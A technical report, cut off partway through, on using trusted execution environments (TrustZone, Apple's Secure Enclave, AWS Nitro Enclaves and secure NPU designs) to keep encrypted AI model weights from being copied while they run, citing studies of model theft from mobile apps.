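# Trusted execution environments for decrypting AI models: separate processors, security modes, protected memory and security chips

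## Why must an AI model be decrypted to run, and who could copy it then?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the ordinary operating system (Android, Linux or Windows) cannot read its memory. Phone makers have long used TEEs to protect small secrets, mainly cryptographic keys. Companies that put AI models on machines they do not control now want to hide the models, which are much larger, in TEEs too, because encryption alone protects a model only until someone runs it.

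A thief who wants to steal an AI model mostly needs one file of numbers, called weights. A neural network adjusts its weights during training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. The finished model consists of the weights and a comparatively short description of how to arrange them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids the expense of training. The thief still needs the model's design, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

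### Encrypted in storage, readable in use

A model file is easy to encrypt. A cipher such as AES combines the weights with a secret key to produce ciphertext, which is useless to anyone without that key. Good ciphertext looks like random noise, so it has high entropy, a measure of randomness that can reach at most 8 bits per byte. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used entropy to identify which model files developers had encrypted. The encrypted files scored very close to 8, while ordinary model files mostly fell between 3.5 and 7.5.

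Running an AI model, called inference, means multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results, layer after layer. If a weight is 3 and the input is 2, the processor needs to get 6. An ordinary cipher replaces the 3 with an unrelated value, and multiplying that by 2 gives nonsense. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says that these operations need direct access to the values, so the weights must be in plaintext, or readable form, when they are used. A language model uses its weights for every token it writes, so they must stay in plaintext for as long as the conversation lasts.

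Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to decrypt the model, because it allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. As of June 2025, however, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference requires.

A model that is encrypted in storage can still be copied while it is in use. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of model theft from devices, illustrates this with a fictional thief, Alice, who wants the model inside a health app that diagnoses skin cancer. She downloads the app from Google Play and unpacks it with a free tool, but the developer, Bob, has encrypted the model file. She then installs the app on her own phone and asks it for a diagnosis, which forces the app to decrypt the model. Without a TEE, the decrypted model would be in the app's memory, where Alice could copy it with Frida, a widely used program for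 injecting code into running apps. Bob runs the model in a TEE, which stops her at this step.

Where the app gets its key makes little difference. Sun and colleagues found that some model vendors' software checks the customer's licence before it decrypts anything. This stops an unlicensed copy of the app from working, but a thief can still run a licensed copy on their own phone, and the phone will then hold the model in plaintext.

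### What researchers found in real apps

In the earliest large count, in 2019, Xu and colleagues examined 16,500 apps from Google Play. According to a summary by Nayan and colleagues, Xu's team recovered 211 models, of which developers had encrypted 19.2 percent and obfuscated 39.2 percent. Obfuscation scrambles a model's names and structure to make it harder to understand, but a thief can often run the model without understanding it.

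A year later, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, in a study that most later papers still rely on. They found 1,468 apps that carried models on the device. Of these, 602 (41 percent) shipped their models unencrypted, so anyone could steal a model by downloading the app and unzipping it. Only 26 percent of the machine-learning apps on Google Play protected their models, compared with 66 percent on 360 Mobile Assistant.

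They then attacked the encrypted models, deliberately using simple methods. Their tool waited until an app was about to release a large block of memory, because by then the app had finished decrypting the model and had usually not erased it. To recognise a model among other data, the tool searched for words such as "conv1", a common name for a network layer, or for a block of exactly the same size as the encrypted file. In 53 of the 82 cases they tried, they never got the model to run, often because the app first required a local phone number or bank account. In the other 29, they recovered 18 models, or 62 percent, though the paper gives 66 percent and others have repeated that figure. Because vendors sell the same model to many customers, recovering those 18 models exposed 347 apps.

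More layers of encryption do not help if the app removes them all before running the model. One lending app in the sample had encrypted its models twice. The decrypted outer layer was an archive of encrypted files, and the researchers found the plaintext of one of those files in another block of memory a little later.

Later evidence is mixed on whether most encrypted models can be copied this way. *THEMIS* (2025), a study of watermarks for models on devices, tried the same extraction approach on several real apps and failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some apps used decryption functions that the method did not recognise, so it found nothing in the memory blocks. Other models were extracted, and so were no longer secret, but they lacked the notes on input and output that a thief needs to use them. Better tools have also appeared. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on decompiling neural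 networks, reports that an automated system named DeMistify ran 82.73 percent of the models it targeted. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review of the field, still calls model theft "far from trivial", because developers use customised encryption and unusual software. This seems fair, but these obstacles mean more work for a thief rather than secure protection, since a determined engineer can work out a home-made decryption routine and has to do it only once per vendor.

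The newest census covers a different population, the models that Apple builds into its own operating systems for jobs such as filtering text messages. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, gathered 1,137 model files from system images and two devices, and found that 368 of them expose learned parameters in plaintext. For 43 of the 281 weight files behind that count, the test relied on samples in which every value was the same, so the evidence is weak. The count does not show that Apple encrypts the other 769, since the test for separate weight files checks for only one number format. Apple may also see little reason to protect a model such as a spam filter. The census does not show how often outside developers protect their models today, and the figures for them are more than six years old.

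When Sun and colleagues warned twelve large vendors, five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of them was waiting for hardware that could do it.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

Pattern Labs and Anthropic define a TEE by three properties. The hardware prevents even the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, from accessing the TEE's memory. Debugging features are off, so nobody outside can pause the program, step through it or read its performance counters. And the TEE can produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which hardware and software are running.

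Memory isolation closes the gap that Alice exploited. The ban on debugging closes a side door to the same place, since a debugger exists precisely to show what a program holds in memory. Attestation answers a separate worry, that of the model's owner, who is usually far away and must decide whether to let a given machine decrypt the model. The core of the statement is a measurement: a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the loaded software. If someone changes the software, the fingerprint changes, and the owner can withhold the key. (The word also has a looser use. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a later security guide, applies it to assurances about a model's fairness or performance, which have nothing to do with decryption.)

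An attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is secure. A program that writes its weights to a log file will still produce a valid attestation. Specialists therefore care about the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. In *TZ-LLM*, a system for running language models inside a phone's TEE, the trusted computing base consists of the TEE's own small operating system, a driver for the NPU (the phone's accelerator for AI models), the program that runs the model, the chip's security hardware and the firmware that controls it, and the NPU (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). A serious bug in any of these could expose the weights, so designers try to keep the trusted computing base small. The ordinary NPU driver for the test board, together with the parts of Linux it relies on, would have added an estimated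 60,000 lines of code to it.

No TEE prevents theft by imitation. In Nayan and colleagues' scenario, Alice fails to read the memory, so she sends the model chosen questions and trains an imitation on the answers. This gives her a substitute, perhaps a close one, but not the weights.

### Four attackers

How much protection a model needs depends on who is after it.

**A malicious app** starts with the least access. Phones confine each app to its own memory and files, so a malicious one must exploit a flaw in the operating system before it can read another app's decrypted model. Unencrypted model files can be an easier target. Agyemang and colleagues note that an ordinary app on an Apple device may load any model from a path the system allows it to read, including some of the system's own models.

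**A device owner with full software control** doesn't need to exploit a flaw in anyone else's phone. Alice is in this position, as were Sun and colleagues when they played the attacker. The owner can unlock the phone, replace the operating system, and run the app as often as they like. Huang and colleagues note that reading a model from memory is practical on a device the attacker has prepared, but much harder on a stranger's phone in normal use. That difficulty doesn't protect a company from copying, because the attacker needs only one prepared phone.

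**A cloud operator** runs the hypervisor, the software that hosts customers' virtual machines and can normally read those machines' memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even a provider that bars its staff from logging in to the machines keeps administrative controls that can duplicate the machines or change their security settings. An outsider who breaks into the provider's systems gains the same powers.

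**Someone with physical access to the machine** can bypass the software by reading memory chips directly or by fitting an interposer, a small circuit board between processor and memory module that observes or alters the traffic. The device owner has this access, and a data-centre technician may too. Many designs for phones do not try to stop such attacks. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory because the phone hardware they use does not encrypt its memory. *ASGARD*, a 2025 design by Moon, Kim and colleagues that protects models with virtual machines on a phone-class chip, likewise assumes that nobody tampers with the accelerator or its wiring. A claim that a system "protects the model" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these people the system is meant to stop.

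### What RAND asks for

RAND sorts attackers by resources instead of position, and defines five security levels by the strongest operation that a system could probably withstand.

| Level | The system can likely withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
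| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable nation-states |

The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the rest: RAND says only that one "could plausibly" claim such protection, and in 2024 it considered the level out of reach. Encryption in storage appears at SL1 already. TEEs enter at SL4, and since each level includes the measures below it, they apply to SL5 too. RAND asks for three assurances:

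1. The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
2. A key that the TEE itself generates, and that exists nowhere else, encrypts the weights.
3. The TEE runs only signed code that its owner has specified and audited in advance. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases the model's response. It cannot output the weights, the key, or anything else that does not come directly from the model.

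RAND noted that the GPU TEEs of mid-2024 did not meet the first of these requirements, and it asked for the technology only "when available". The experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step but said it was not yet ready for production. The second requirement is stricter than much current practice, in which a key management service outside the TEE holds the key and releases it after checking an attestation. The third addresses the log-file problem, which attestation alone does not solve.

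### Four kinds of hardware, and a problem of size

Four kinds of hardware can keep a key, and sometimes the running model, away from the operating system:

- A separate processor with its own memory runs its own software, and the main processor can only send it requests.
- A processor with a security mode, such as Arm's TrustZone in phones, switches between an ordinary state and a protected one that has memory of its own.
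- Servers and some GPUs encrypt or seal off the memory of a whole workload, so that the hypervisor cannot read it.
- A security chip holds keys and performs a few operations with them, but has no room for a model.

Room turns out to be the main difficulty. Take Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they need

8,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 8 GB.

A phone's hardware typically reserves 10 to 32 MB of secure memory for the TEE, according to Moon and colleagues. The model is 250 to 800 times that size. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces it to 4 GB, which is still 125 times the upper figure. At most, 32 MB holds 32 million one-byte weights, and fewer in practice because the program and its intermediate results also need space. Many older app models are small enough to fit. Of the 15 stolen models that Sun and colleagues list, the largest took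 up 20 MB and most were under 4 MB. Language models are too large, and the largest models on servers, with up to a few trillion weights, take up terabytes.

A phone maker could reserve more memory, but that would leave less for everything else. Wang and colleagues put ordinary smartphones at 24 GB of memory or less, so reserving 8 GB for one model would take up at least a third of it, even when the model isn't running. Speed is also a constraint. More than half of the machine-learning apps that Sun and colleagues found (797 of 1,468) used the phone's GPU, which software inside a phone's TEE could not easily access.

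## How does a separate processor with its own memory keep a decrypted model away from the operating system?

An operating system can read an app's memory because its kernel controls the page tables, the lists that determine which parts of memory each program may use. If an app decrypts a model, the kernel can map the same memory for itself and read the model. Decrypting the model on a second processor prevents this because the main processor cannot read the second processor's memory.

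Using separate cores also reduces leaks through caches, the small, fast memories where each core keeps recently used data. A program that shares a cache with another can time its own reads to infer which addresses the other has used. This kind of indirect leak is called a side channel. Programs on different cores usually have separate small caches, although they may still share a larger one.

This approach began with IBM's secure coprocessors, which banks used to protect their keys. The best known, the IBM 4758 of the late 1990s, was an add-in card with its own processor and memory, and it erased its secrets if someone tried to open its casing. Few later products are as separate. Some have their own processor but use a reserved region of the memory chips that the rest of the computer uses, and others only borrow cores from the main processor.

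### Apple's Secure Enclave

The Secure Enclave has been in every iPhone since the 5s and protects encryption keys and face and fingerprint data. According to *The Secure Enclave*, part of Apple's platform security guide, it sits on the same chip as the main processor but has its own dedicated processor. It also has its own boot ROM (start-up code that nobody can change), an AES engine for encryption, a random number generator and a small storage device on a private connection. Its main memory is a region of the DRAM, the memory chips that the whole phone uses.

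Encryption keeps that region private. At each start-up, the boot ROM generates a random key, and a circuit called the Memory Protection Engine encrypts every block that the Secure Enclave writes. The circuit also stores an authentication tag next to each block, a short code computed from the key and the block's contents. When the Secure Enclave reads the block back, the circuit checks the tag. If someone has altered the block, the check fails, and the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts.

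An attacker could get around tags alone by recording an old block with its valid tag and later putting both back. Since the A11 chip of 2017, each tag has therefore also depended on a number that changes with every write. A tree of further checks protects these numbers, and the top of the tree is stored in memory inside the Secure Enclave. This guarantees freshness, meaning that memory returns the latest value written. Someone who fits an interposer between the chip and its memory sees only ciphertext and cannot replay it.

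The main processor still helps start the Secure Enclave. The main processor's boot loader, iBoot, sets aside the memory region, and the main processor then sends the Secure Enclave its operating system, sepOS. The Secure Enclave's boot ROM copies sepOS into protected memory before checking Apple's signature, so nobody can swap the software between the check and its use.

During manufacture, each chip also receives a random key that neither Apple nor its suppliers can read. The AES engine can decrypt data with keys derived from it, but even sepOS cannot extract those derived keys. Only one phone could decrypt a model encrypted under such a key.

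### How the Neural Engine works for the Secure Enclave

Face ID uses a neural network to convert camera images and depth maps into a mathematical representation of a face. The Secure Enclave's processor is poorly suited to running this network because Apple gives it a low clock speed to help it resist attacks on its clock and power supply. In the A11 to A13 chips, Apple therefore built a dedicated neural engine into the Secure Enclave. The engine read memory directly, and a filter controlled by sepOS limited it to authorised regions.

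Since the A14 and M1 chips of 2020, the Secure Enclave has shared the Neural Engine with ordinary apps. A hardware controller switches the Neural Engine between Secure Enclave tasks and app tasks, and resets its state at every switch. The Secure Enclave and the Neural Engine exchange data through a memory range with a second encryption key, so the Neural Engine doesn't need access to the Secure Enclave's private range.

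The reset matters because memory encryption protects data only while it is in the DRAM. Feng, Feng and colleagues point out in *sNPU* that an NPU also has a scratchpad, a fast internal memory that holds weights and intermediate results in plaintext. They cite LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability in Apple, AMD and Qualcomm hardware that let one program read what another had left in an accelerator's local memory.

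Apple designed this arrangement to protect people's face data. An outside developer cannot use it to protect a model, because the Secure Enclave runs only software that Apple has signed. Bob, the developer of the skin cancer app, could store a key in the Secure Enclave but not run his model there.

For heavier work, Apple has recently turned to the main processor instead of a separate one. In November 2026 it described Secure Exclaves, which process camera and microphone data on devices such as HomeView, a product that recognises up to six people. They can run more demanding AI models than the Secure Enclave, but *Apple Secure Exclaves* (ilsoftware.it) explains that they use the main processor's cores. A component with more privileges than the kernel controls the page tables and keeps the kernel out. *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (Pogorelec,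 2026) describes how HomeView loads face and voice models from protected storage into an exclave. The rest of the system receives only a simple result, such as whether the device has recognised an enrolled user. In this report's terms, an exclave is a security mode of the main processor.

### Flaws in and around the Secure Enclave

In 2017 a hacker published the key that decrypted the Secure Enclave's software on the iPhone 5s. This let others study the code but did not give them users' keys. Three years later the Chinese research team Pangu announced a hardware flaw in the Secure Enclave of older chips that Apple could not fix with a software update.

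Two other exploits attack the main processor's boot ROM. Checkm8, from 2019, affects the A5 to A11 chips, and usbliter8, from June 2026, affects the A12 and A13. Apple cannot patch either exploit. Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* reports that usbliter8 lets an attacker start the phone with an unsigned boot loader. TechRepublic's *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide, No Software Fix Available* reports that the attacker must have the phone in hand and connect special hardware to its USB port.

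The usbliter8 researchers did not break into the Secure Enclave, but they warn that the exploit opens more ways to attack it. The likely reason is that, in Apple's design, an attacker who replaces iBoot controls the step that sets aside the Secure Enclave's memory and can send it any software as a candidate for sepOS. The Secure Enclave's own boot ROM should still reject anything without Apple's signature, a second check that an app decrypting its model in ordinary memory does not have.

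### AWS Nitro Enclaves

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers something similar on its servers, and customers can run their own code in it. A customer who rents a virtual machine can split off part of it as a Nitro Enclave, a second virtual machine on the same server. The original machine is called the parent.

The enclave takes its cores and memory from the parent, which cannot use them while the enclave is running. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves*, the enclave gets at least 64 MiB of memory and runs on dedicated cores, and the parent must keep its first core. AWS's c5.4xlarge machine, for example, has eight cores and 32 GiB of memory, so an enclave could take at most seven of the cores and part of the memory.

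An enclave has no disk, no network connection and no way to log in. Its only link to the outside is a vsock, a local channel to the parent. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, even the parent's administrator cannot read the enclave's memory.

The enclave's cores are physically separate for as long as it runs, but its memory is a region of the server's ordinary memory, and AWS's hypervisor keeps the parent instance out of it. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a review by a security firm, therefore treats the hypervisor as one of the things a customer has to trust.

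### Loading an encrypted model into an enclave

AWS demonstrates the process with MedGemma 4B, a medical language model from Google with about 4 billion weights. In a real deployment, the model's owner and the hospital that uses it would have separate accounts, and the hospital would control the parent. The model then reaches the enclave as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, and a key management service encrypts the data key with a second key. This is envelope encryption. The encrypted weights go into online storage.
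2. The owner prepares an enclave image, which contains a small Linux system and llama.cpp, a program that runs language models. Hashes of this image go into the policy for the second key.
3. The hospital starts the enclave. The hypervisor measures the image and signs an attestation that contains the hashes.
4. The parent fetches the encrypted weights and passes them through the vsock. It could keep a copy, but the copy would be unreadable.
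5. The enclave sends its attestation and a public key through the parent to the key management service. If the hashes match the policy, the service returns the data key.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in its own memory and starts the model. Questions and answers then travel through the vsock.

The parent handles the traffic in the fifth step, but it cannot read the data key on the way back. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) explains that the key management service encrypts its response with the enclave's public key, so only the enclave can decrypt it.

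AWS runs its demonstration in debug mode, which lets the reader see the enclave's start-up messages. A real deployment would have to turn debug mode off. The demonstration hides the model from the hospital's administrators, but it records each question and answer in a database outside the enclave, where they can read the conversations.

A server has far more memory than a phone's TEE, though an enclave uses it inefficiently. Because the enclave has no disk, its files take up memory too, and Trail of Bits found that files could fill only about 40 to 50 percent of the total. At two bytes per weight, MedGemma 4B needs

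4,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 8 GB.

An enclave that stores the decrypted model as a file would need 16 to 20 GB of memory, or 32 to 40 GB if it also kept the encrypted file. A program could use less memory by decrypting the model piece by piece as it arrives.

Speed is harder to fix. The machine in AWS's example, a c7i.12xlarge, has no GPU, so llama.cpp runs the model on ordinary processor cores. This can work for a small model, but large language models normally need accelerators.

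### How separate is a Nitro Enclave?

AWS and Trail of Bits describe the enclave's caches somewhat differently. AWS says in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* that an enclave shares no cores or memory with its parent, and that virtual machines never share the small caches that belong to a core. It says some virtual machines share parts of the larger L3 cache, but never at the same time. Trail of Bits concluded that an enclave may, in the worst case, share the L3 cache with its parent. It called the practical danger debatable, but cited research that found attacks through a shared cache feasible in a public cloud.

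A cache attack is probably a greater threat to the data key than to the model's weights. The attack reveals which addresses a program reads, and badly written encryption code may read different addresses for different keys. The multiplications in a neural network mostly read the same addresses in the same order, whatever the weights' values. Trail of Bits recommends encryption code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. A customer can also give the enclave a whole group of cores with its own L3 cache, but this means renting a much larger machine.

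The enclave's own software is another weak point. It includes a full Linux kernel, and Trail of Bits advises treating a break-in to any component as a break-in to the whole enclave. If a specially written prompt triggered a serious bug in llama.cpp, the attacker could read the weights without breaking into the hypervisor.

Whether an enclave protects a model from AWS itself depends on AWS's hypervisor and hardware. AWS says the system gives its staff no way to access customers' machines, and has written this into its service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. In slides, AWS (2026) also presents a mathematical proof that the code isolating virtual machines from each other works correctly.

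This is more evidence than most cloud providers' customers get, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can't easily verify limits on a provider's staff. A proof about the code does not show that a particular server is running it, and neither does the attestation, because AWS's own hypervisor signs it. A Nitro Enclave therefore gives strong protection against a customer who controls the parent instance, but weaker assurance against a dishonest or compromised provider.

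### NPUs that protect themselves

A language model needs fast hardware, so some researchers want to build the protection into the NPU. In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues consider an NPU on its own card, with its own memory chips and a connection to the main processor. They trust both processors but assume that an attacker may control the operating system, read the memory chips and tamper with the connection.

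The NPU therefore encrypts whatever it writes to its memory. For each block, it computes a pad, a string of random-looking bits, from a secret key, the block's address and a counter that increases with each write:

pad = AES(key; address, counter)

ciphertext = plaintext XOR pad

XOR combines two strings bit by bit, and applying the same pad again restores the plaintext. A tag, which also depends on the address and counter, makes tampering detectable. If an attacker moves a valid block to another address, its tag no longer matches.

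When a model moves from the main processor's memory to the NPU's, software rearranges the weights so the NPU can read them in one continuous run. This changes the weights' addresses and invalidates the pads and tags that depend on them. Earlier designs rely on the main processor for some or all of the checks. Peng and colleagues found that the resulting communication between the two processors took up about 40 percent of the time spent generating tokens after the first.

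SecNPU adds a small table to the NPU that converts each new address back to the original one, so the existing pads and tags remain valid. Eight circuits then check blocks in parallel. The NPU also receives the tags while it processes the user's prompt, when it does a lot of arithmetic and leaves memory bandwidth unused.

Peng and colleagues simulated the design on ten open models with 1.1 to 9 billion weights, and compared it with an unprotected NPU:

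| Design | Where the checks happen | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| TNPU | On the main processor | 70.9% |
| TensorTEE | Partly on the main processor | 38.0% |
| SecNPU | On the NPU | 13.3% |

A reply that takes 10 seconds without protection would take about 11.3 seconds with SecNPU. The design increases the chip's area by 1.63 percent and its power use by 6.6 percent. These figures assume an accelerator like Google's first TPU, an AI chip from 2015. Current accelerators read memory much faster and would probably need more encryption circuits to keep up.

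SecNPU also requires a trustworthy main processor, despite being described as "CPU-decoupled", because the main processor prepares the first set of tags in software. The NPU produces its first token before it has checked the data it received, so tampering could affect that token. Peng and colleagues leave side channels out of their threat model.

Encrypting the memory does not protect the plaintext inside the NPU. Feng and colleagues' design, sNPU, addresses this by dividing the scratchpad and the NPU's internal network between protected and ordinary tasks, so that both can run at once. In a prototype on a reprogrammable chip, it reduced the runtime overhead of access checks from as much as 20 percent to zero, with less than 1 percent more hardware. It does not protect against physical attacks on memory, so an NPU that had to resist both kinds of attacker would need something like the two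 designs combined.

### What is separate, and what it costs

Product descriptions often call all of these designs "isolated" or "separate", but the hardware differs considerably:

| Design | Processor | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 | Its own | Its own chips, inside a protective casing |
| Secure Enclave | Its own, on the phone's main chip | An encrypted region of the phone's memory |
| Neural Engine since the A14 | Shared with ordinary apps, with a reset at each switch | A region with a second encryption key |
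| Secure Exclaves | The main processor's cores, in a secure mode | A region closed to the kernel |
| Nitro Enclave | Whole cores taken from the parent | A region of the server's memory, closed to the parent |
| SecNPU (simulated) | Its own | Its own chips, with encrypted contents |

More separation generally means more idle hardware. A face-recognition engine inside the Secure Enclave sits idle between unlocks, which may be why Apple switched to a shared one. Feng and colleagues report that some phone makers reserve one NPU core for protected tasks and another for ordinary ones. This is simple and safe, but neither kind of task can use the other's core when it is free. AWS says it doesn't charge extra for enclaves, but the customer still pays for the cores and memory taken from the parent.

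A Nitro Enclave loses everything when it stops, and AWS provides no built-in way to seal data (encrypt it so that only the same enclave can read it later). So each new enclave has to load the encrypted model and obtain the data key again.

For a company that wants to protect its own model, being able to run its code on the separate processor matters more than any of these drawbacks. Apple keeps other people's code out of the Secure Enclave, which removes a large source of bugs but also excludes every outside model. AWS lets customers choose the code and leaves them responsible for its mistakes. A company that wants to run its model on customers' phones can use neither, so it depends on whatever protection the phone's main processor offers.

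## How does a processor with a security mode decrypt and run a model?

On most Android phones, the main processor runs protected software using TrustZone, a security mode in Arm's processor designs. The same cores alternate between running Android and the protected software.

TZ-LLM, the research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses TrustZone to run an 8 GB language model. TrustZone software normally has very little memory and no access to the NPU, and most of TZ-LLM's design deals with these two limits.

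### One processor with two states

Arm's developer guide *Learn the architecture* (2020) describes a secure state and a non-secure state. Android and its apps run in the non-secure state. The TEE runs in the secure state and consists of a small operating system and a few programs called trusted applications. Secure software can read all of the phone's memory, but non-secure software can read only the non-secure part.

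Suppose an app wants a trusted application to run a model. The switch works as follows:

1. The app asks the ordinary kernel for help, because apps cannot switch the processor's state themselves.
2. The kernel executes an instruction named SMC, for "secure monitor call". The core stops its current work and jumps to the monitor, a piece of firmware with the highest privileges on the chip.
3. The monitor saves the core's registers, which hold the values in current use, and loads the values that the secure side had earlier. Most registers exist only once, so without this step each side would find the other's data in them.
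4. The monitor changes the bit that sets the state and starts the TEE's operating system, which passes the request to the trusted application.
5. The answer returns through the monitor in the same way.

Changing the state protects data only if the hardware also checks memory requests. Each request from a core carries a label that marks it as secure or non-secure. A circuit between the cores and the memory, the TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC), checks this label. Secure software gives the controller a list of memory regions, and the controller rejects any non-secure request for an address inside them. Caches store the same label with their data, so ordinary code cannot read a secure value from a cache by using the same address.

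Many devices can read and write memory without involving a core, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The ordinary kernel cannot read secure memory itself, but it could obtain the contents if it were able to make the NPU copy them into ordinary memory. The TZASC therefore also controls which devices can access each secure region. A second circuit, the TrustZone Protection Controller (TZPC), stops non-secure code from controlling devices that belong to the secure side. When such a device finishes a job, its interrupt (the signal that reports this) goes to the TEE.

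The processor controls debugging separately for the two states, so a phone maker can let developers debug their own apps on a finished phone while keeping debuggers out of the TEE.

### Why TrustZone software has so little room

Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) report in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* that OP-TEE, a widely used open-source operating system for TrustZone, offers 32 MB of memory. They explain that vendors deliberately restrict memory and GPU access because software in the secure state has such high privileges that each added feature gives attackers another way to take over the whole phone.

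A phone maker normally sets the amount of secure memory when the phone starts, and it stays fixed. Reserving enough for a language model would slow down everything else. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB of memory was already using 8.83 GB just after starting. When they permanently reserved 8 GB for the secure side on a 16 GB test board, the throughput of an ordinary database fell 43 percent, from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second.

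The alternative is to take the memory when a user sends the model a request and return it afterwards. TZ-LLM does this, but then has to load and decrypt at least part of the model again for each request.

### From encrypted flash to the first token

Wang and colleagues built TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with a phone-class Rockchip processor, 16 GB of memory and an NPU. The TEE runs llama.cpp as a trusted application. Their largest model was the 8 GB version of Llama-3-8B.

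The encrypted model is in the phone's flash storage, where the ordinary operating system can copy it. The model key, which decrypts the weights, is also in flash, but it is encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects and that only the TEE's operating system can use. This is envelope encryption, as in the Nitro Enclave example, but the second key is inside the device instead of in a cloud service. The TEE's operating system gives the decrypted model key only to the trusted application that runs the model.

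Wang and colleagues first measured a plain version, which completes each step before it starts the next:

| Step | Time for Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|
| Start llama.cpp, read the model's description and prepare its vocabulary | 2.3 s |
| Obtain 8 GB of memory | up to 4.2 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from flash | about 4.2 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |
| Total | 11.6 s |

The time for reading from flash is the total minus the time for the other three steps. It is consistent with the board's reading speed of about 2 GB per second. Decryption, which is needed only for security, takes the least time.

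After these 11.6 seconds, the model still has to process the prompt before it can write anything. With a prompt of 512 tokens, this took 164 seconds on the processor's cores, so a user would wait almost three minutes for the first token. The NPU processes prompts for this model 12.5 times as fast, which would reduce the 164 seconds to about 13. TZ-LLM therefore needs the NPU most of all, and with it, the 11.6-second start becomes a large part of the wait.

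### Why secure memory must be in one piece

An operating system usually divides memory into 4 KB pages and gives a program whichever pages are free. The 8 GB for Llama-3-8B would consist of about two million pages scattered across the memory chips. The program can still use them as one continuous range, because its page tables give them consecutive virtual addresses.

The TZASC defines regions by their physical memory addresses, and each region has one start and one end. Wang and colleagues count eight regions, while Arm's TZC-400 controller supports up to nine. Neither is enough to protect two million scattered pages, so the model has to occupy one or two unbroken stretches of memory.

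Linux can provide such a stretch through its Contiguous Memory Allocator. The kernel sets aside an area at start-up and lets ordinary programs use it, but only for pages that it can move. When the TEE needs the area, the kernel copies each occupied page elsewhere, corrects the page tables and releases the old page. On a busy device, one core cleared 1.9 GB per second:

8 GB ÷ 1.9 GB per second ≈ 4.2 seconds.

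With four cores, the rate was 3.8 GB per second. This is faster than the flash storage can deliver the weights, so the kernel can clear memory for one part of the model while another part is still loading.

### Loading one layer while computing another

A neural network uses its weights in a fixed order. The first layer needs only its own weights, and the program knows which it will need next. TZ-LLM therefore starts computing as soon as the first weights are ready. In simplified form, the work overlaps like this:

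| Flash storage | Processor cores | NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Reads layer 1 | Clear memory for layer 2 | Waits |
| Reads layer 2 | Decrypt layer 1, clear memory for layer 3 | Waits |
| Reads layer 3 | Decrypt layer 2, clear memory for layer 4 | Computes layer 1 |

The cores are often the bottleneck, because they clear memory, decrypt weights and do some of the model's arithmetic. TZ-LLM gives priority to arithmetic that is ready to run. If there is none, the cores prepare whichever weights the model will need soonest. TZ-LLM also splits decryption and memory clearing into small pieces, so that urgent arithmetic can interrupt them. The time to the first token was within 10 percent of the theoretical minimum when a fifth of the weights were already in memory and other programs filled most of the remaining space.

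The ordinary operating system still controls the flash storage, so it has to load the encrypted weights into newly cleared memory that it can access. The TEE then extends its secure region to cover this memory and decrypts the weights in place. This avoids a second copy of the data, and the plaintext appears only after the ordinary operating system has lost access to the memory.

A malicious operating system could give the TEE the wrong memory or altered weights. The TEE therefore checks that each new piece of memory adjoins the last, and it verifies the weights with checksums.

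After the reply, TZ-LLM erases and returns memory starting from the end of the region, where the last layers are. If the phone has memory to spare, the first layers stay decrypted in secure memory, and the next request can start with them immediately. TZ-LLM also saves an encrypted snapshot of llama.cpp after it starts up, which avoids most of the 2.3 seconds in the first row of the earlier table.

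This method is less efficient for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. TZ-LLM cannot determine in advance which weights a token will use, so it loads them all.

### Sharing the NPU through a small trusted driver

Ordinary apps use the NPU for tasks such as improving photos, so the TEE cannot keep it permanently. A simple solution would be to give the TEE and the ordinary system each a complete driver, and restart it at every switch. But restarting took 32 milliseconds on the test board, and this design would add the large ordinary driver and its Linux dependencies to the trusted computing base.

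Wang and colleagues split the work instead. The ordinary driver keeps the job queue and manages the NPU's power and clock speed. A trusted driver of about 1,000 lines only starts secure jobs and receives their results. A secure job runs in these steps:

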